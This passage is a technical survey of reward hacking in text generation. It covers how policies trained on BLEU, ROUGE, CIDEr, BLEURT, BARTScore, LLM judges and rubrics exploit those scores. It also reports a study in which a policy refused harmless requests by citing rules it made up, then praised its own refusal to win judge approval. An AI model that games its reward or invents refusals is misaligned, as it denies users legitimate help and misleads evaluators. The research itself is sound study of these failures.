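Because the score uses a geometric mean, an output that shares no four-word sequence with the reference has $p_4 = 0$ and scores zero overall. Developers who score single outputs usually smooth the counts to avoid zeros, but matching a stock phrase such as "at the end of" can still raise the score sharply.

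### ROUGE

ROUGE started as a measure of recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the output contains. Recall alone would favour endless outputs, so researchers usually report the F-score, which combines it with precision. For single words (ROUGE-1), with $m$ matches, this is

$$F = \frac{2m}{c + r}.$$

ROUGE-L uses the same formula, but $m$ is the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

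ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so a reference with its words reversed scores a perfect 1. ROUGE-L depends on order, but it gives a matching phrase the same credit as the same words scattered in the same order across a paragraph.

Padding can also raise the score under this formula. Adding one word that has probability $q$ of matching changes the expected score from $2m/(c+r)$ to $2(m+q)/(c+r+1)$, which is an increase whenever $q > F/2$. At an F-score of 0.4, adding any word with more than a 20% chance of matching raises the expected score, even if it makes the sentence worse. Common words such as "the" and "to" are often that likely to match.

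### A worked example

Suppose the reference is "the council approved the new bridge on Monday". The table shows five outputs and their scores against this reference. The scoring ignores capitals and punctuation, as ROUGE software normally does.

| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors backed a new bridge this week | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| the council approved the. On Monday. The new bridge | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
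| the council rejected the new bridge on Monday | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| the council approved the new bridge | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| the council approved the new bridge on a | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

The first output is a fair paraphrase, but it shares only "new" and "bridge" with the reference. The output has seven words and the reference has eight, so two matches give a ROUGE-1 F-score of $4/15$, or 0.27. The second output is garbled, but its nine words include all eight from the reference, so its ROUGE-1 F-score is $16/17$, or 0.94. Its longest common subsequence with the reference is "the council approved the new bridge", which is six words, so its ROUGE-L is $12/17$, or 0.71. Its BLEU would drop to 0.37 if the full stops counted as words, but that is still well above the paraphrase's score.

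The third output reverses the council's decision but loses only one word match. It scores higher on ROUGE than the fourth, which is true and complete except that it leaves out the day. Adding "on a" to the fourth output ruins the sentence but raises all three scores. Only "on" matches the reference, but the two added words make the output as long as the reference, which removes BLEU's brevity penalty.

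### CIDEr and unfinished captions

For each $n$, CIDEr turns a caption into a vector $g_n$ with one entry per n-gram. The entry is the n-gram's frequency in the caption multiplied by $\log(N/d)$, where $N$ is the number of images in the collection and $d$ the number whose human captions contain that n-gram. The score for a caption $y$ is its average cosine similarity to the human captions $s_1, \dots, s_M$ of the same image:

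$$\text{CIDEr}_n(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{g_n(y) \cdot g_n(s_j)}{\lVert g_n(y)\rVert\, \lVert g_n(s_j)\rVert}.$$

CIDEr averages this cosine similarity over $n$ from 1 to 4. Cosine similarity depends on the proportions of the words, not their number, so doubling every word count doesn't change the single-word part of the score. The usual training version, CIDEr-D, therefore limits credit for repeated n-grams and multiplies each term by $e^{-(\ell_y - \ell_j)^2/72}$, where $\ell_y$ and $\ell_j$ are the lengths of the two captions.

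Common phrases such as "with a" have low weights, so adding one poses little risk to the score. The phrase adds little to the denominator if no human caption contains it, and it adds to the numerator if one does. It can also bring the caption closer to the favoured length. A caption two words shorter than its reference has a length factor of 0.946, so adding any two words raises the factor by almost 6%.

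When Rennie and colleagues developed self-critical training, fragments such as "with a" kept appearing at the ends of captions. They solved the problem by counting the end marker, the token a model produces to stop writing, as a word. An unfinished caption then contains "with a" followed by the end marker, a sequence that matches nothing in human captions and has a high weight because it is so rare. *Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning* (2017) reports endings such as "a woman is talking to a" and largely prevents them in the same way.

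In *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018) measured how often captioning models trained on MSCOCO photographs end captions with phrases such as "with a" or "on a". After self-critical training, the plain model did so in 46.4% of its captions and a model with an attention mechanism in 43.7%. After maximum-likelihood training, the same models never did. One caption with such an ending, "a tall building with a clock tower with a", had a CIDEr of 160.1, well above the model's average of about 102.

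Guo and colleagues then removed the endings and scored the captions again.

| Model | CIDEr after likelihood training | CIDEr after self-critical training | CIDEr with endings removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 89.8 | 101.8 | 96.1 |
| With attention | 95.1 | 105.7 | 100.8 |

The endings accounted for nearly half of the CIDEr gain in both models. Compared with scores after likelihood training, METEOR without the endings was slightly lower, while BLEU-4 was still higher.

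They also trained a model that could choose a word only if it completed a four-word sequence found at least five times in the training captions. This eliminated the unfinished endings and lowered CIDEr from 105.7 to 102.0. Even so, people preferred the constrained model's caption in 400 of 1,000 judgements on 200 images and the unconstrained model's in 251, with 349 ties. When a small neural language model did the filtering instead, CIDEr was 105.9 with no unfinished endings, so that score could be reached without the exploit.

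### Choosing summaries by ROUGE

Word overlap can be a poor guide to quality even when summaries are grammatical. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tested this without training on ROUGE. They had a 1.3-billion-parameter model write up to 2,048 summaries of a Reddit post, kept the one that scored highest on either ROUGE or one of three reward models trained on human comparisons, and asked people to judge it. As the number of candidates grew, the quality of the summaries chosen using ROUGE peaked earlier than with any of the reward models, and at a substantially lower level, then fell much faster.

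Choosing among samples doesn't change the network, so this is only indirect evidence about training. The result probably carries over to training, because Stiennon and colleagues found that selection and reinforcement learning gave summaries of similar quality when they reached the same average reward. Paulus and colleagues reported in 2017 that training on ROUGE alone gave high scores but poor readability.

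Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often different scores matched a human labeler's choice between two summaries from the same model. Random guessing would match 50% of the time.

| Model that wrote the summaries | ROUGE | Longer summary | 6.7B reward model | Another labeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, trained on human summaries | 57.7% | 54.4% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| 6.7B, trained on human summaries | 56.9% | 56.9% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
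| 6.7B, trained on human feedback | 49.9% | 55.8% | 62.3% | 60.4% |

ROUGE was no better than chance at predicting which of two summaries from the best model labelers would prefer, and worse than picking the longer one. These summaries were harder to rank, since even the labelers agreed less often, but the reward model still did clearly better than chance. A developer who trains on ROUGE therefore risks the metric no longer separating better summaries from worse ones just as the policy becomes good. Shuffling a summary's sentences also had little effect on its ROUGE score, because most word sequences stay intact.

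### SPICE and SPIDEr

In *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) trained a captioning model on SPICE, a metric intended to be closer to meaning than word overlap is. SPICE converts captions into graphs of objects, attributes and relations, and compares the graphs. It agreed with human ratings better than the older metrics did. But the trained model described a fire engine as a double-decker bus "on a street with a bus on the street with a bus". Repetition and bad grammar barely affected the score as long as the software could parse the sentence.

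*The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) found the same kind of failure with CAPTURE, a metric for detailed captions. A trivial method scored well by producing text that amounted to several short, generic captions strung together.

Liu and colleagues say that a caption metric should give good captions high scores, and should give high scores only to good captions. Both conditions apply to any training score. SPICE met the first condition but not the second. Comparing a metric with human ratings of systems that were not trained on it mostly tests the first condition.

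They therefore added CIDEr to SPICE with equal weight and called the sum SPIDEr. They compared three versions of one captioning model: one trained with maximum likelihood, one with SPIDEr, and one with a weighted sum of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE. Three raters judged each version's captions for 492 test images as bad, okay, good or excellent, and they used the majority rating for each caption.

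The model trained on the four standard metrics scored higher than the SPIDEr model on all four, including a CIDEr of 1.013 against 1.000. But the raters judged about 4 percentage points more of the SPIDEr model's captions to be at least okay ($p = 0.014$). Someone choosing by the standard metrics would therefore have picked the model that the raters judged worse.

Both models still did significantly better than the likelihood-trained one, whose captions the raters accepted only 38% of the time. The raters accepted 87% of a sample of human captions. Training on word overlap improved the captions, even though the metrics could not be used to identify the best model.

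### Grammar correction with GLEU

Human judges and the metric agreed more closely in Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2017), *Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning*. Their system rewrites learners' sentences, and their training score was GLEU, a version of BLEU for this task. In grammar correction most words of the input are already right, so a policy could earn a high BLEU by copying it unchanged. GLEU works against this by also comparing the output with the source sentence:

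$$p'_n = \frac{N(H,R) - \left[N(H,S) - N(H,S,R)\right]}{N(H)}.$$

$H$ is the output, $R$ the reference and $S$ the source. $N(H)$ is the number of n-grams in the output, and the other terms count n-grams that the listed texts share. The bracket counts n-grams that appear in both the output and the source but not in the reference. An uncorrected error therefore lowers the score in two ways, because it fails to match the reference and also cancels a correct match elsewhere.

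Sakaguchi and colleagues trained the model with maximum likelihood for 600,000 updates, then on GLEU for another 600,000, with 20 sampled corrections per sentence. For evaluation, they used four human corrections of each sentence and asked crowd workers to rank the systems on 200 test sentences.

| Version of the test sentences | GLEU | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Original, uncorrected | 40.54 | −0.760 |
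| Maximum likelihood | 52.75 | −0.110 |
| Trained on GLEU | 53.98 | 0.111 |
| Human correction | 62.37 | 1.565 |

Training on GLEU raised both scores, including on a separate development set. However, the likelihood baseline had only 900,000 updates in total, so some of the gain may come from longer training. GLEU also disagreed with human judgment on the test sentences, where people ranked three older correction systems in the reverse of their GLEU order.

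Grammatical error correction leaves less room for exploits than captioning does, because the source sentence determines most of the output and GLEU already penalizes the most obvious shortcut. But training on GLEU does not guarantee that the correction preserves the meaning. The GLEU-trained model changed the misspelt "Fish firming" to "Fish shops", which reads well but means something different.

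### BLEU as a reward for instruction following

The most surprising result in BLEU's favour comes from general instruction following, a much less constrained task. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained language models on this task with GRPO, using BLEU against a reference response as the only reward.

With references from five strong language models, BLEU agreed with human choices between pairs of chatbot responses 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.1% for always picking the longer response. An intuitive explanation is that a response that gets the facts and the requested format right shares more phrases with a good reference. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where equivalent answers can look very different.

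They then trained three models on 5,000 prompts each and averaged the results across four benchmarks graded by another language model. "Supervised" means maximum-likelihood training on the same references for as many update steps as the GRPO runs.

| Starting model | Before | BLEU reward | Reward model | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 37.7 |
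| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 32.1 |

Two annotators compared 120 pairs of responses from two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, one trained on BLEU and the other on a reward model. The first annotator judged the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the second did so in 52.5%. Chang and colleagues conclude that the two models are about equally good. The evidence is thin, because both annotators were co-authors and the percentages count ties in BLEU's favour. The second annotator preferred the reward-model-trained model's response outright in 47.5% of pairs.

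Still, the outputs show none of the damage seen in captioning. The BLEU-trained 7B model had a phrase repetition rate of 15.5%, slightly above the reward-model-trained model's 13.2% but below a supervised model's 20.1%. Its answers scored higher than the reward-model-trained model's on an automatic fact-checking measure for two of three question sets, and about the same for the third.

### Why BLEU may have worked here

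Chang and colleagues credit stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. Some of their experiments are relevant to this explanation. The runs below all use Qwen2.5-7B and 1,000 prompts. "Hard" prompts are those on which the untrained model's responses had the lowest BLEU.

| Prompts | References | Reward | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 34.3 |
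| Hard | Original dataset | BLEU | 45.3 |
| Random | Original dataset | BLEU | 40.7 |
| Easy | Original dataset | BLEU | 33.4 |
| Hard | Claude-3.7-Sonnet | BLEU | 42.4 |
| Hard | Gemini-2.5-Pro | BLEU | 34.6 |
| Hard | – | Reward model | 44.1 |

The choice of prompts made the difference between an 11-point gain and no gain. One plausible reason is that a low BLEU often meant the untrained model had failed to follow the instruction at all, so raising BLEU required a real improvement. Where the response already resembled the reference, the remaining room for gain was mostly in wording. The reward model was much less sensitive to the choice of prompts. Most of the prompts Chang and colleagues used were writing tasks, on which BLEU had agreed well with human judgments.

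References mattered almost as much, and a strong model's references were not always good. Gemini's references in the training pool averaged about 670 tokens, while the policy could write at most 512. In the earlier comparison of chatbot responses, Gemini's references were on average 4.5 times as long as the responses. At that ratio the brevity penalty is $e^{-3.5}$, or 0.03, so BLEU is close to zero and depends heavily on length. Claude's references were 1.6 times as long as the responses, which gives a penalty of 0.55.

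More references don't automatically prevent gaming. MSCOCO has at least five human captions per image, and the captioning models still learned to end captions in "with a". In Chang and colleagues' training runs, using five references per prompt did slightly worse than using the dataset's single original reference (44.2 against 45.3).

The starting model probably matters too, but the evidence for this is less direct. Guo and colleagues also started from a likelihood-trained model, so likelihood training beforehand is not enough. But a large pretrained model assigns very little probability to broken sentences, so they seldom appear among the eight sampled responses. Training on BLEU gave the smaller Qwen model 61% of the gain that training on the reward model did, and gave the larger one 89%. Chang and colleagues had to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 supervised examples before they could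 use it.

Another possible explanation is that BLEU worked mainly as an indirect way to imitate good responses, in which case most of the gain came from the references. Supervised training on the references for the same number of steps did about as well as the BLEU reward on two models and better on the third.

The training was also short, with one pass through 5,000 prompts (1,250 steps) at a low learning rate. When Stiennon and colleagues selected more strongly for ROUGE, quality rose and then fell, so a short run may stop before the fall. Chang and colleagues did not test longer runs, so nobody knows whether their models would have started to exploit BLEU with more training.

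## How learned metrics and model judges are gamed

An output has to contain words from the reference to score well on a word-overlap metric such as BLEU, but some outputs score well on a learned metric whatever the reference is. Training on a learned metric can therefore fail more completely than training on BLEU. In the worst case, the policy writes the same sentence for a large share of its inputs.

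### Training a metric on human ratings

Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, describe how they built the metric of that name. They started from BERT, a network pretrained on large amounts of text, which reads the reference and the output together and produces a vector $v$. A linear layer turns the vector into a predicted rating, $\hat h = w \cdot v + b$. Training then adjusts the whole network to reduce the squared error against the human ratings $h_1, \dots, h_N$:

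$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (h_n - \hat h_n)^2.$$

Human ratings are scarce. For the 2017 edition of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, there were only 5,360 rated translations to train on. Sellam and colleagues therefore trained BLEURT to predict automatic scores before training it to predict human ratings. They took 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia and altered them by replacing words, deleting words, and translating them into another language and back. This gave about 6.5 million pairs of an original and an altered version. The automatic scores for each pair included BLEU, ROUGE and the probability that one text logically implies the other.

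BLEURT agreed with human ratings much better than word overlap did. On the 2017 translations into English, its correlation with those ratings averaged 0.82 across seven source languages, compared with 0.48 for BLEU computed on single sentences.

Both kinds of training data would contain few fluent sentences unrelated to the reference, because the rated translations came from systems built to translate the source and the artificial pairs were two versions of the same passage. Sellam and colleagues deleted words partly to prepare BLEURT for empty or truncated outputs, but they note that nobody has access to the systems a metric will score in the future. They also warn that a metric trained on ratings from 2015 may fail to distinguish between the best systems of 2019. Training a policy on the metric can move its outputs even further from the metric's training data.

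### Why a high correlation is not enough

Suppose a metric's scores correlate at 0.80 with human ratings on ordinary translations, and one translation in a thousand is then replaced with a worthless one. Each worthless translation has a metric score three standard deviations above the average metric score and a human rating three standard deviations below the average human rating. The correlation over the whole set falls only to 0.78.

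A metric can correlate well with human ratings and still give its highest scores to a rare kind of bad translation. Correlation is averaged over a fixed set of outputs, so these translations would barely affect it, and a test set of a few hundred sentences might not contain any. But a policy that maximises the expected score would write only translations of this kind, because training searches for the outputs with the highest scores.

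### One sentence for hundreds of inputs

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used this search to look for faults in metrics. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions. They first trained each model on human translations by maximum likelihood, then continued with minimum risk training on one metric at a time, using 12 candidate translations per sentence. They kept the version of the model that scored highest on that metric.

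Three of the metrics (BLEURT, COMET and UniTE) were trained on human ratings. Two others, BERTScore and BARTScore, use pretrained networks without any ratings. BERTScore matches the words of the output to those of the reference by the similarity of their vectors. BARTScore uses the probability that the language model BART assigns to one text given the other. The last metric was BLEU.

The table shows how much four of the scores changed on English–German translation, relative to the likelihood-trained model. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

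| Metric used in training | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | −14.8% | −3.0% | +1.7% | +13.4% |
| UniTE | −31.7% | −11.5% | −0.4% | +2.7% |
| BLEURT | −100% | −107.5% | +15.0% | −435.0% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −176.8% | −79.8% | −574.4% |

Yan and colleagues had already used BLEU to choose the likelihood-trained model, so training on BLEU changed nothing. Training on BLEURT raised BLEURT by 15% but reduced BLEU to almost zero. Training on BARTScore raised it by 92%, but every other score fell sharply.

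After training on BLEURT, the model translated 689 of the 3,003 test sentences into the same German hotel review, which praises the location and the helpful staff twice. Another 386 outputs differed from it by one capital letter. Together, the two versions made up more than a third of the model's outputs on the test set. BLEURT gave this review 0.87 when the reference was "123", and 0.83 when the reference was "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such a sentence a universal translation.

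Training a German–English translation model on BARTScore led it to output "Mallorca!" over and over. The two most frequent outputs, which differed only in the number of repetitions, appeared 141 and 137 times. Yan and colleagues also trained on a version of BARTScore that measures how probable the reference is, given the output. The model then learned endings that it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score.

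Training on BLEURT made the model collapse when it translated from English into German or Chinese. But on the three pairs into English, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE rose while the other metrics stayed fairly steady. Training on BARTScore lowered the other metrics in all six directions.

### Why a hotel review

Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the English–German training data, with near-identical sentences about clean, comfortable rooms. A model trained on this data already assigns such sentences a fairly high probability, so it can produce one for an unrelated input, and BLEURT fails to penalise it. Yan and colleagues suggest that BLEURT's training data may have had a similar bias, because it derives from translation data and the artificial examples may have amplified the noise in it.

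The first half of this explanation accounts for why the model chose that sentence, but not for why BLEURT gave it the score it did. The models for both directions trained on the same sentence pairs, so the German–English model had seen just as many hotel reviews, yet it did not collapse. BLEURT must have been less reliable on German than on English. Yan and colleagues did not test this by retraining BLEURT on different data, so this part of the explanation remains a conjecture.

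For BARTScore, they propose a different cause. A metric based on a language model's probabilities tends to favour text that is easy to predict, such as one word repeated. This weakness would come from the metric's design, not from any particular set of ratings.

### Two remedies and a measure of repetition

Yan and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the collapse on English–German. One was to mix the loss for the metric with the maximum-likelihood loss:

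$$L = \lambda L_{\text{metric}} + (1 - \lambda) L_{\text{ML}}.$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, the learned metrics rose while BLEU and BERTScore held steady. Training on BLEURT alone raised BLEURT, COMET and UniTE more in the early steps, before the collapse, but BLEU and BERTScore were already falling.

The other remedy was to train on two metrics at once. Combining BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET avoided the collapse, and training on BLEURT and COMET raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%. An output has to score well on both metrics to benefit from a flaw in one of them, and the hotel review scored well only on BLEURT.

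To confirm that the repeated sentences had gone, they computed the entropy of the outputs,

$$H = -\sum_s f_s \log_2 f_s,$$

where $f_s$ is the share of the test outputs that consist of sentence $s$. If all 3,003 outputs are different, the entropy is $\log_2 3003$, or 11.55. The human references reached this value, and so did the models trained on either pair of metrics. The model trained on BLEURT alone had an entropy of 6.58, which is what 96 equally common sentences would give.

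Entropy takes little compute and needs no references, but it detects repetition only when entire outputs are identical. A policy that added the same meaningless ending to 3,003 different translations would also score 11.55.

No human rated these translations, so the evidence that the remedies improved quality comes from other metrics. Yan and colleagues found that metrics built on the same pretrained network, such as COMET and UniTE, rise and fall together, so a gain in UniTE only weakly confirms a gain in COMET. They also acknowledge that their method cannot reveal a flaw that all the metrics share.

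### When BLEU falls but the translations hold up

A hotel review is clearly a bad translation of a news story, even without human raters to judge it. The fall in BLEU after training on COMET or UniTE is harder to interpret. Yan and colleagues think these models may have learned to express the meaning of the reference in different words, which would lower BLEU.

Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, examined this possibility with human judges. They trained on BLEURT with a ranking loss instead of the policy gradient. The model produced ten candidates for each source sentence, and training raised the model's own score for the candidate with the highest BLEURT relative to its score for the one with the lowest. English was the target language in all four language pairs.

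| Source language | BLEU before | BLEU after | BLEURT before | BLEURT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.11 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.20 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.81 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.202 |

On Japanese, BLEU fell by eight points, which would normally suggest much worse translations. Shu and colleagues then asked crowd workers to compare translations from the original and BLEURT-trained models, using 50 sentences from each language except Romanian. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided.

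| Quality judged | All three languages: BLEURT-trained model better | Worse | Japanese only: better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the source's content | 23% | 17% | 22% | 20% |
| Adequacy of meaning | 24% | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Fluency | 21% | 21% | 24% | 22% |

Shu and colleagues conclude that training on BLEURT improved coverage, but their evidence is weak. The BLEURT-trained model won 23% of 150 comparisons and lost 17%, or roughly 35 wins and 26 losses, a difference that chance would often produce. The workers also judged mainly by the reference, since reading the source was optional. But the table shows no sign of serious damage, even on Japanese, where the model's BLEU score fell by more than a quarter.

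Shu and colleagues also read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply and BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 of them better than the original model's version, 10 about the same and 5 worse. In one case the reference had "recent scientific achievements", and the model changed "modern scientific breakthroughs" to "the latest scientific breakthroughs". The new version is closer in meaning to the reference, although BLEU does not count "latest" as a match. They also found a weakness in BLEURT, which could give quite different scores to two sentences that differed only in a rare surname.

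A fall in another metric therefore does not prove reward hacking, but the size of the fall helps to distinguish paraphrase from nonsense. A BLEU of zero over a whole test set, as in the hotel-review case, means that the outputs share almost no phrases with the references, which ordinary paraphrasing would not cause.

In other experiments, metrics not used in training also improved. Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, trained two translation models with GRPO on the average of COMETKiwi, a quality-estimation metric, and LaBSE, which measures how close the source and the translation are in meaning. Neither score needs a reference translation. The separate metric chrF++, which counts shared character sequences, improved on all 13 target languages, by up to 5 points for Traditional Chinese. In a small human study on four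 of the languages, people noticed the large gains but not the small ones.

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues suspect hacking in only one case, Yoruba with the larger model, where chrF++ rose by 0.12 and a reference-based version of COMET fell by 0.006. Both changes are tiny, so they are weak evidence of hacking, but they are a reason to read the outputs. Before training, COMETKiwi on its own had also ranked Yoruba translations less reliably than LaBSE had (a correlation with known quality of 0.81, against 0.94).

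### Three causes of overrated outputs

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies three ways a learned score can overrate bad outputs. Human raters may make a systematic mistake (annotation noise), a harmless feature may happen to accompany good ratings (naturally occurring spurious correlation), or the policy may write outputs unlike anything the raters saw (covariate shift).

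They first reproduced each cause with Sudoku, where a program can check the true quality exactly. The policy received the first 36 to 80 cells of a valid grid and had to fill in the rest. A classifier trained on labelled grids then scored the completed grid by estimating the probability that it was valid.

| Cause | Flaw in the classifier's training data | Classifier's accuracy on held-out grids | Valid grids from the trained policy |
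|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation noise | 500 invalid grids, all ending in 7, carry the label "valid" | 99.3% | under 15% |
| Spurious correlation | Nearly all invalid grids repeat a number in the last nine cells | 99.9% | about 7% |
| Covariate shift | Every grid ends in 1 | 96.5% | under 10% |

In the noise experiment, 500 of the million examples (0.05%) had wrong labels, and these were the only grids that ended in 7. The classifier learned to accept this ending, and it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that Pang and colleagues tried. During training, the share of the policy's grids ending in 7 rose to about 85%, and the average score rose above 0.8 while most grids were invalid. A model trained by maximum likelihood on the same flawed examples still wrote valid grids 74.7% of the time. Training on a score can make a rare error the most common output, whereas maximum likelihood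 reproduces an error about as often as it occurs in the data.

A metric can learn a spurious correlation even when its training data is labelled correctly. Pang and colleagues showed this with real translations from Chinese into English, in which experts had marked the most serious errors, up to five per translation. They trained a metric to predict, for each word, whether it lay outside the marked errors, and then trained a translation model on these predictions. The experts had left 98.3% of ellipses ("...") unmarked, probably because the people and systems that produced the translations had used them sensibly. The metric learned to treat ellipses as nearly always correct, and soon more than three quarters of the model's translations contained one. The model's BLEU score was 23.1 after likelihood training, but never exceeded 21.0 during training on the metric.

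In another run the word was "conduct". It made up 0.01% of the words in the data, and the experts had left about 95% of its uses unmarked. The trained model wrote that 66 countries "have been able to conduct the evidence". In a third run the expression was "in accordance with". The KL penalty did not prevent this in any of the runs. Banning any one expression would probably not have helped for long, since the expression differed from run to run.

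Covariate shift, where a metric scores outputs unlike those it was trained on, can lead a model to produce very short outputs. Pang and colleagues trained a summariser to score well on a classifier that judged whether a summary was faithful to a group of articles. The classifier was right 79% of the time, but the shortest summary in its training data had seven tokens, and more than 90% of the trained model's summaries had at most two. A summary that short contains almost nothing that could be false, so labelling it faithful was not clearly wrong.

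BLEURT has a similar weakness with long, repetitive text. Of the 247,157 rated translations used to train it, only 58 repeated more than 40% of their three-word sequences. Pang and colleagues trained a German–English model on a compact version of BLEURT, which raised the score on the test set from 63.9 to 65.5. For source sentences of more than 180 tokens, BLEURT gave highly repetitive translations an average score of 42.7 and translations with little repetition 42.3. Because BLEURT didn't penalize repetition, the translations became more repetitive as training went on.

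This complicates the good results for BLEURT on translation into English. Yan et al. and Shu et al. judged whole test sets or samples of mostly short sentences, so their evaluations would not reveal a fault confined to very long sentences.

The fix depends on the cause. Correcting 500 labels would have fixed the first Sudoku classifier. Fixing the other two faults requires ratings of new kinds of output, such as misplaced ellipses or two-word summaries, which a developer may not see until the policy starts producing them.

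### Judges that agree with a better judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether policies learn to fool a judge that is a large language model and, unlike BLEURT, can read instructions and explain its verdict. The task was general instruction following, and they treated gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller models to imitate its scores from 0 to 9, used these as judges to train policies with GRPO, and then used gpt-oss-120b to score the policies' responses.

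Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The table shows their agreement with the large judge on ordinary responses, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Small judge | Agreement | Large judge's scores for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the large judge | 89.7 | Similar to the above |
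| 8B, reasoning, not shown the large judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Similar to the above |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the large judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the large judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

It would not have been possible to predict from the agreement figures which judges would fail. The 4B judge in the fourth row had the lowest agreement, but the policies trained with it scored well with the large judge. The policy trained with the second judge hacked it, even though that judge had the highest agreement. Every policy trained with a judge that didn't reason ended up severely hacking the reward, with nearly perfect scores from the small judge. Using a larger judge only delayed the hacking, and adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

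The two apparent successes were failures of another kind. The large judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs of the Llama-3.1-8B policy. In every one, the policy refused a harmless request by citing rules it had made up, then added text that presented the refusal as correct. The large judge gave these responses high scores, even after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to warn against this behaviour.

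The exploit also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared each response with one from a fixed baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above the 85.2% of Gemini 2.5, a much stronger model, but 39.1% on hard prompts. A second policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, used related tricks and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. The two Qwen policies in the main experiment scored lower on Arena-Hard, so the result also depends on the starting model.

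Reading a few dozen outputs would have exposed the exploit at any point after the scores rose sharply, but the independent scores could not expose it because the judges shared the weakness. The small reasoning judges had learned their reasoning from the large judge, which may explain why policies trained against them fooled it so well, but doesn't explain why those policies also fooled GPT-4.1.

A model judge can be gamed even when it is given the correct answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which the judge had a reference solution and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it. The run collapsed because the judge accepted responses that contained only a generic opening phrase, of the kind that usually introduces a solution. A program that compares final answers would have rejected these responses.

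### Rubrics

Developers often try to make a judge stricter by giving it a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the score is the weighted share that it meets:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding among the ways in which policies exploit such scores. It also introduces a testbed that gives the judge a known bias, so that researchers can study how the bias leads to hacking during training.

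Rubric-based grading can fail because the judge applies the rubric wrongly or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same responses.

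Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge on 92% of both. To track the hacking over time, Mahmoud and colleagues checked every 25 steps which criteria the training judge had newly started to credit, and computed the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

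The results were similar on HealthBench, an outside benchmark that scores medical conversations against doctor-written rubrics. The policy trained with the weak judge reached its highest HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although its training score was still rising. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score was still improving at the last checkpoint.

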